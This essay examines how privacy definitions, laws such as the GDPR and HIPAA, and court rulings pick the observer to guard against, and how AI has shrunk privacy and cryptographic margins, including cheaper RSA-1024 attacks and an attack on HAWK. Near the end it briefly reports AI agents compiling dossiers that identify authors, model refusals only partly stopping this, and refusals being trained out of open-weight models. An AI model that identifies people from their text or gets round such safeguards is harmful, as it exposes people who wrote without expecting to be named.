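The pairs let the designer protect some facts and publish others. A hospital could pair "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but not pair "Bob is ill" with "Bob is healthy". An observer may then find out that Bob is ill, but not which disease he has. For salaries, the pairs could be ranges, so that an observer can learn roughly what Bob earns, but not to within $10,000.

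The strength of the promise depends on the set of distributions. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that the definition is equivalent to differential privacy if the secrets are each person's presence and data, and the set contains exactly the distributions in which people's records are independent. If the set includes any distribution with correlated records, some differentially private programs leak more than the definition allows.

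A cautious designer might include every possible distribution. The program then has to produce any given release with nearly the same probability for all data sets, because some observer believes that each record determines all the others. A town with no cancer patients and a town with 10,000 would get almost the same distribution of answers, so nobody could learn anything useful from the answers. Kifer and Machanavajjhala conclude that a release with an assumption-free guarantee is hardly more useful than no release.

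Pufferfish doesn't limit the observer's computing power, so a better predictor can't break the guarantee, but someone with side information that the designer didn't foresee can. Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that a definition with a single θ fails against observers who believe something else, and they leave it to experts in each field to choose a reasonable set of θs. For the flu data, the expert would have to know that households fall ill together.

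### Is a prediction a violation of privacy?

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, and a working paper by Kenny and colleagues soon criticized the system. They built predictors that guess a person's ethnicity from their surname and where they live, and tested them on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictors built from differentially private data appeared to be as accurate as one built from the 2010 census data, so the researchers concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

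Ten specialists, including Dwork, Naor, Nissim and Smith, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). Their example is Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that he smokes can infer from research completed before he was born that he has a raised risk of cancer. They argue that this research can't have violated his privacy, and that to say it did "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They also argue that the equal accuracy of the predictors showed that the system worked as intended, since it preserved general patterns while protecting each person's answers.

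They add that a prediction isn't really about the individual, because it changes if you replace "smoker" with "non-smoker" or if the person moves house. This argument is weaker, because a stolen list of patients and their diagnoses also gives a different answer if you look up a different name. The cancer research differs from the stolen list because deleting Mr. S's record leaves the research practically unchanged but removes him from the list, and differential privacy measures this difference.

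Others judge a prediction by its effect on the person it concerns. Someone who loses a job because an employer correctly predicted an illness is harmed just as much when the prediction came from strangers' data. Han and Wang (2015), in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, argue that learning about one record from others can disclose private information if the inference is accurate enough, and that differential privacy assumes this is not a violation. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff uses the term "predictive privacy" for people's interest in not having sensitive facts about them predicted from the data of many others. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, return to Dalenius's measure and study how much differential privacy still limits the change in an observer's beliefs when records are correlated.

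The best argument on this side is that withholding consent can't protect people from predictions based on thousands of other people's data. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If those researchers had used differential privacy, each participant could be sure that their own photograph had hardly affected the network. But anyone could still use the network on a photograph of a participant, or of someone who had refused to take part. A person who thought the study too dangerous would gain almost nothing by staying out and would have to persuade other people to stay out.

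In a blog post that Tschantz and colleagues summarize, McSherry replies that preventing such inferences would stop people from using data at all, and that perhaps people should expect privacy only for data they own. This is persuasive about lung cancer, where the prediction is vague and almost everyone benefits from the discovery, but less so when a prediction is nearly certain and benefits only the person making it.

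Neither side disputes the mathematics. The specialists' argument shows that the census didn't break its promise to the people who answered it, but leaves open whether an employer who applies a predictor to a particular person wrongs that person. A definition that covers only how a statistic is computed can't settle that question, which is about how the employer uses a prediction.

The same distinction applies to language models. GPT-4 could infer Melbourne from the mention of a hook turn because people widely associate the manoeuvre with that city. Training the model with differential privacy for each writer would have limited what it could learn from any one of them, but it could still have learned that association.

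### One person's text

Differential privacy works well for a count of thousands of people because each person barely changes the total. A forum comment is a data set with a single record, from one contributor, and changing that record can turn it into any other text. Software that rewrites comments with ε = 1 must therefore produce any given output with similar probability whether the writer complained about a hook turn or posted a recipe for soup.

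Suppose a reader only wants to know which of 1,000 equally likely topics the original comment was about. Without the rewritten comment, they have a 0.1% chance of guessing right. With it, the chance is at most 0.27%, so the rewritten comment is nearly useless to them.

A larger ε lets more of the meaning through. To give the reader even a 50% chance of naming the topic, e^ε must be at least 999, which makes ε about 6.9. But a guarantee that weak also allows an observer who thought Melbourne and Oslo equally likely to become 99.9% sure of the right one. The definition treats all differences between texts alike, so the software can't use the larger allowance for the topic and keep the smaller one for the city. (The smallest budget for the scrambled Yelp reviews was 18.7. As a value of ε, this would allow a factor of about 130 million.)

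A Pufferfish-style definition could protect the city alone, with "the writer lives in Melbourne" and "the writer lives in Oslo" as a pair of secrets. The software could then leave the topic recognizable wherever it gives no clue to the city. But the designer would have to supply a θ for each observer, which requires the probability of each text in each city. Those probabilities are unknown, and a capacity bound would need them too. The designer could use a language model's estimates instead, but the guarantee would then cover only observers who know no more about the two cities' habits than those estimates capture.

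## How do laws and designers choose the observer to guard against?

A law that protected people from every possible observer would have to ban nearly all publication, so lawmakers guard against a typical one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only information about identifiable people. Under Recital 26, part of the preamble that guides its interpretation, an organisation must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, whether by itself or by somebody else, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If there are no such means, the data are anonymous and the regulation doesn't apply.

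The GDPR assumes an observer with limited resources. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice added that a means of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The assumed observer is therefore also fairly law-abiding. Anonymity is harder to claim under this test than it was in 2016, because Lermen and colleagues write that an AI agent can now do in minutes what could take an investigator hours.

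### One text, two legal answers

The recital leaves open whose means count when data pass from one organisation to another. That question reached the Court of Justice after a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, as the Court explains in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB invited their comments, replaced the names with random codes, and sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, only the SRB could link the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told the commenters that it would share anything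 with Deloitte.

The law firm Jones Day, in *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), sums up the ruling in three points. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data are not always personal data from the recipient's perspective. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, so, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds, the duty is assessed from the SRB's viewpoint. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

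The same comments can therefore be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. Lawyers call this the "relative" approach, and it matches the idea of usable information, which also depends on who is reading. But the codes hid only the names. A recipient with a capable language model might work out who wrote a comment from its content and wording, without the SRB's list. If so, the unchanged comments become personal data for that recipient too.

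In 2007 a joint working party of EU regulators advised that an organisation planning to keep data for ten years should consider whether someone could identify the people in it as late as the ninth year. So when the typical observer becomes more capable, the GDPR covers more material, including old files. Whoever holds such a file then needs a legal basis for keeping it and must answer requests for access or deletion. These duties help only when the holder of a copy is known. The law's scope could also become very broad, since almost any text may eventually reveal its author. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection might become "the law of everything".

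In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. One amendment would write the relative approach into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them. That last part is risky because it lets each holder assess only its own abilities, when the observer to guard against is the most capable one the data will eventually reach.

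The amendment may not survive. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to negotiate for keeping the current definition and adding wording on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a text, so the current definition remains in force.

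### The anticipated recipient

US law lets the holder of health data describe the observer more precisely. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can share records freely after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, provided it doesn't know that the rest could still identify someone. Alternatively, it can ask a statistical expert, who must document an analysis showing a "very small" risk that an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the records together with other reasonably available information. The same records can therefore pass if they are meant for a university team but fail if they are meant for a public website.

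The health department's 2012 guidance sets no number for "very small". According to the guidance, some experts certify data only for a limited time, because technology and the available information change. When such a certificate expires, an expert reassesses only future releases, and records that the hospital has already shared don't automatically lose their status. The hospital therefore doesn't have to attempt an impossible recall, but the earlier approval does nothing for a patient whose record later becomes identifiable.

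### Technology in general public use

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court tied privacy to what ordinary people can observe. Federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Growing it indoors takes strong lamps, which give off heat. The agents pointed a thermal camera at the house from a car on the street and found that part of it was unusually warm. The Court ruled five to four that this was a search, which normally requires a warrant, because the camera had revealed details of the home that the agents could not otherwise have learned without going inside, and the technology was "not in general public use".

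The government argued that the camera had recorded only heat on the outside of the house. The dissenting judges added that the agents had merely drawn an inference from that heat. The majority answered that an inference can still be the product of a search. That answer matters well beyond thermal cameras, because other information that looks harmless can also reveal a secret, as the heat revealed the lamps.

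The reference to general use is the weak part of the ruling, because thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, called the criterion "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy grows as such devices spread. He was right that the test can remove protection as the typical observer becomes more capable, whereas the GDPR then protects more data. The majority did leave room for broader protection by writing that the rule applies "at least" where the technology is not in general use, and that judges must take account of more sophisticated systems already in development.

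### Public facts that were hard to collect

Courts have also protected facts that anyone could find in principle. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's summary of one man's criminal record. Much of the information in such a summary is open to the public in some courthouse or police station. The Supreme Court still let the FBI withhold it, because searching through scattered files is very different from requesting a summary stored on one computer. The Court used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that information has when it is scattered.

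The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Google Spain* (2014). It ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked pages stay online, because the search engine assembles a profile that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained, without a warrant, 12,898 location points for one man's phone over 127 days. Although anyone could have seen him in the street on any of those days, the Supreme Court required a warrant, partly because phone records make tracking so much cheaper than following a suspect.

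In all of these cases the FBI, Google or the police held the compilation, and a court could tell them what to do with it. The dossiers in the study by Paleka and colleagues didn't exist until an agent wrote them from separate sources. A judge could still forbid someone to run such an agent, but only after finding out who was running it.

### Ciphers have a margin and a retirement date

Cryptographers expect observers to improve, so they state the assumed observer's capability as a number. A cipher has 112 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^112 operations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the United States, rates RSA with 2048-bit keys at 112 bits and RSA with 1024-bit keys at about 80. The 32-bit difference means that attacking the longer key takes about four billion times as much work. Designers leave a safety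 margin by choosing a key that would take far more work to break than anyone can do today.

AI systems reduced several such margins in 2026. The table gives each improvement in bits, where each bit halves the attacker's work. A core-year is one processor core running for a year.

| Attack | Cost before | Cost after | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging one RSA-1024 signature | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years | 1.8 bits |
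| Factoring each further RSA-1024 key after shared preparation (theoretical) | 1 unit | about 1/30 unit | 4.9 bits |
| Finding a key in the smallest test version of HAWK | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | 26 bits |

The two RSA results come from Google DeepMind, which published them with outside cryptographers. The fullest account in the press is Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. The forgery requires a device that signs data the attacker chooses. After about four billion requests, the attacker can produce a signature that the device never made, without learning the private key. Another group had done this in September in an experiment that lasted five months. Two DeepMind agents repeated it with the same key and algorithm in under four days, using a software imitation of the device. The speedup came mainly from better code. Factoring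 the same key directly would take 500,000 to a million core-years, so the attack takes comparatively little computation only against a device that will sign billions of inputs the attacker chooses.

The factoring method helps an attacker who wants many keys. The preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key, so the method doesn't reduce the work for a single target. Breaking a thousand keys, however, would take as much work as breaking about 34 did before. Like the automated dossiers, the method benefits an observer who is interested in everyone. Antipov notes that nobody has implemented this algorithm and that the estimated reduction comes from a mathematical model.

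Neither result endangers 2048-bit keys, as Kovacs (2026) also reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. The largest RSA number publicly factored has 896 bits. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September with Claude and idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Long before these results, NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys, although systems may still check old signatures.

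A safety margin protects against gradual progress much better than against a new idea. HAWK was a candidate for a standard that would resist quantum computers. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that its model Claude Mythos Preview and a researcher had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, that experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, and that HAWK's designers then withdrew it. The review worked in this case, because the attack was found before anyone relied on the scheme.

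Algorithms already in use are a harder case. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then explained that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The ciphers were therefore always weaker than their stated strength, which measured only the effort required by the best published attack.

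None of these statements names an algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. Soghoian complains that the secrecy leaves everyone else to plan without knowing which algorithm is involved.

Even so, administrators know what to do next, because the field had already planned for replacement. A NIST draft from November 2024 would deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow RSA altogether after 2035. NIST will probably make those dates earlier. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rest on different mathematics, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

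### Messages that someone has already copied

New algorithms protect only new messages. An observer can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a better attack or a quantum computer arrives. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced this problem to an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the cipher, and z the number of years until someone can break it. Some of the data will become readable too early if

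x + y > z.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 30 years, replacing their cipher takes 3 years, and the old cipher is broken in 10. The last record encrypted with the old cipher should stay secret until year 33 but becomes readable in year 10, which is 23 years too soon.

The author of a published text cannot get every copy back, just as the sender of recorded traffic cannot. A cipher's user can get a larger margin by using a longer key, which takes little extra effort and leaves the message unchanged, but a writer has to say less. Nobody can calculate the writer's margin, because bounding how much a paragraph reveals would require probabilities that nobody knows. Fable already recognises some prolific authors from a single text, so for them z is zero.

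### Restraining the observer

If the release can't change, the law can still restrict what people do with it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by using their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would cover using a network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs, however accurate the network is.

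It covers only biometric data, so it doesn't apply to a system that infers the same traits from someone's forum comments. The GDPR fills part of the gap by restricting the processing of data about such traits. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this includes data that reveal the traits only indirectly. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which could disclose the official's sexual orientation.

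The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more general basis for rules of this kind. In her theory of contextual integrity, the setting in which people share information determines the norms for passing it on. A norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the type of information, the person it describes, and the terms on which it may be passed on. A doctor who tells an employer about an illness that a patient disclosed in confidence violates the norm, even if the employer could have guessed. Likewise, someone who mentions a hook turn to other commuters has not offered their home city to an insurer, even if the insurer could infer it from the remark.

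This approach judges observers by their actions, so it doesn't require an estimate of their capabilities. It also answers whether an employer wrongs an employee by using strangers' data to predict the employee's illness, a question differential privacy leaves open. But norms can follow practice. If most landlords profile applicants, applicants will come to expect it. Nissenbaum replies that a common practice must still serve the purposes of its setting, such as healing in medicine. People will often disagree about those purposes, especially for a public forum.

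AI developers can also restrain the observer by training models to decline requests to identify people. The evidence so far is that this works only partly. In the test by Lermen and colleagues on scientists' interviews, the agent refused or abstained in 22 of 33 cases. They count refusals and abstentions together, so it is unknown how many were due to restraint. Li had already identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same collection despite the models' safeguards. Desai and colleagues found that Fable's refusal rate on Reddit comments depended heavily on which Anthropic product delivered the request. Developers have a reason not to make models refuse every such request, since historians and journalists sometimes need to know who wrote an anonymous text.

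A harsher restraint is to stop people from looking for weaknesses at all. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a first look at the findings. He considers such a halt unwise and expects it to fail. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point, drawing on the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from similar discoveries.

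The objection to every rule in this group is that it binds only those who accept it or can be punished for breaking it. A foreign intelligence service will ignore the AI Act, and anyone can download an open-weight model and train the refusals out of it. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, which may include much of the searching people do out of private curiosity.

The usual reply is that advertisers, data brokers, insurers and employers do most large-scale profiling, and they all have offices and bank accounts. This is plausible, though nobody has measured it, and knowing a company's address isn't always enough to make it comply. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company with a huge database of faces, €30.5 million, and complained that earlier fines in other countries had not changed the company's conduct. Still, working at a large scale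 makes a profiler easier to catch. An insurer that screens a million applicants needs staff, contracts and records, any of which can expose it. The agent that compiled dossiers relied partly on commercial databases, so rules for data brokers would also make profiling harder for people who never intended to obey.

The law is much weaker against a former partner with $100 and a single target than against the insurer. The former partner leaves few traces, and a fine comes only after the harm. Only releasing less information protects against both.

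### What a designer can do

Designers can start by asking whether the recipient needs the text. A hospital that wants to know what patients dislike about its wards can publish how many complained about noise, with some random error added, and keep the comments private. The count provides the needed information without giving a language model any text to analyze.

If researchers need more than counts, the hospital can keep the records on its own server and let them send questions, deciding which to accept and how many. The RSA forgery shows why this control matters, because the attack depends on a device that signs whatever the caller supplies. According to Antipov, the attack doesn't apply if the device computes the hash, a short digest of the message, itself. The hospital can also end access by shutting off the server, which it can't do with a published file.

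Designers should record the observer they assumed for any data they release, so that later reviewers can check that assumption. A hospital releasing 2,000 patient comments might note that it expected a research team under contract, with no other records about the patients and no model stronger than those on sale in December 2026. The approval could lapse after a year, or as soon as any model identifies more than one patient in a sample of 200. HIPAA's experts already set similar time limits. A contract can help enforce the time limit by requiring the team to delete its copy unless the hospital renews the approval.

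Renewal means attacking the old release again with new models. A yearly test may be too slow, because several generations of models can appear within a year, so it is better to repeat the test whenever a major new model comes out. AI companies could help by testing for this ability before they release a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for cryptography to give defenders time. If the attack succeeds, the hospital can stop further releases, recall the copies its contracts cover, and warn the patients. If the text is on the open web, the hospital can still warn the patients and take down its own copy, but it can't retrieve the copies other people have made.
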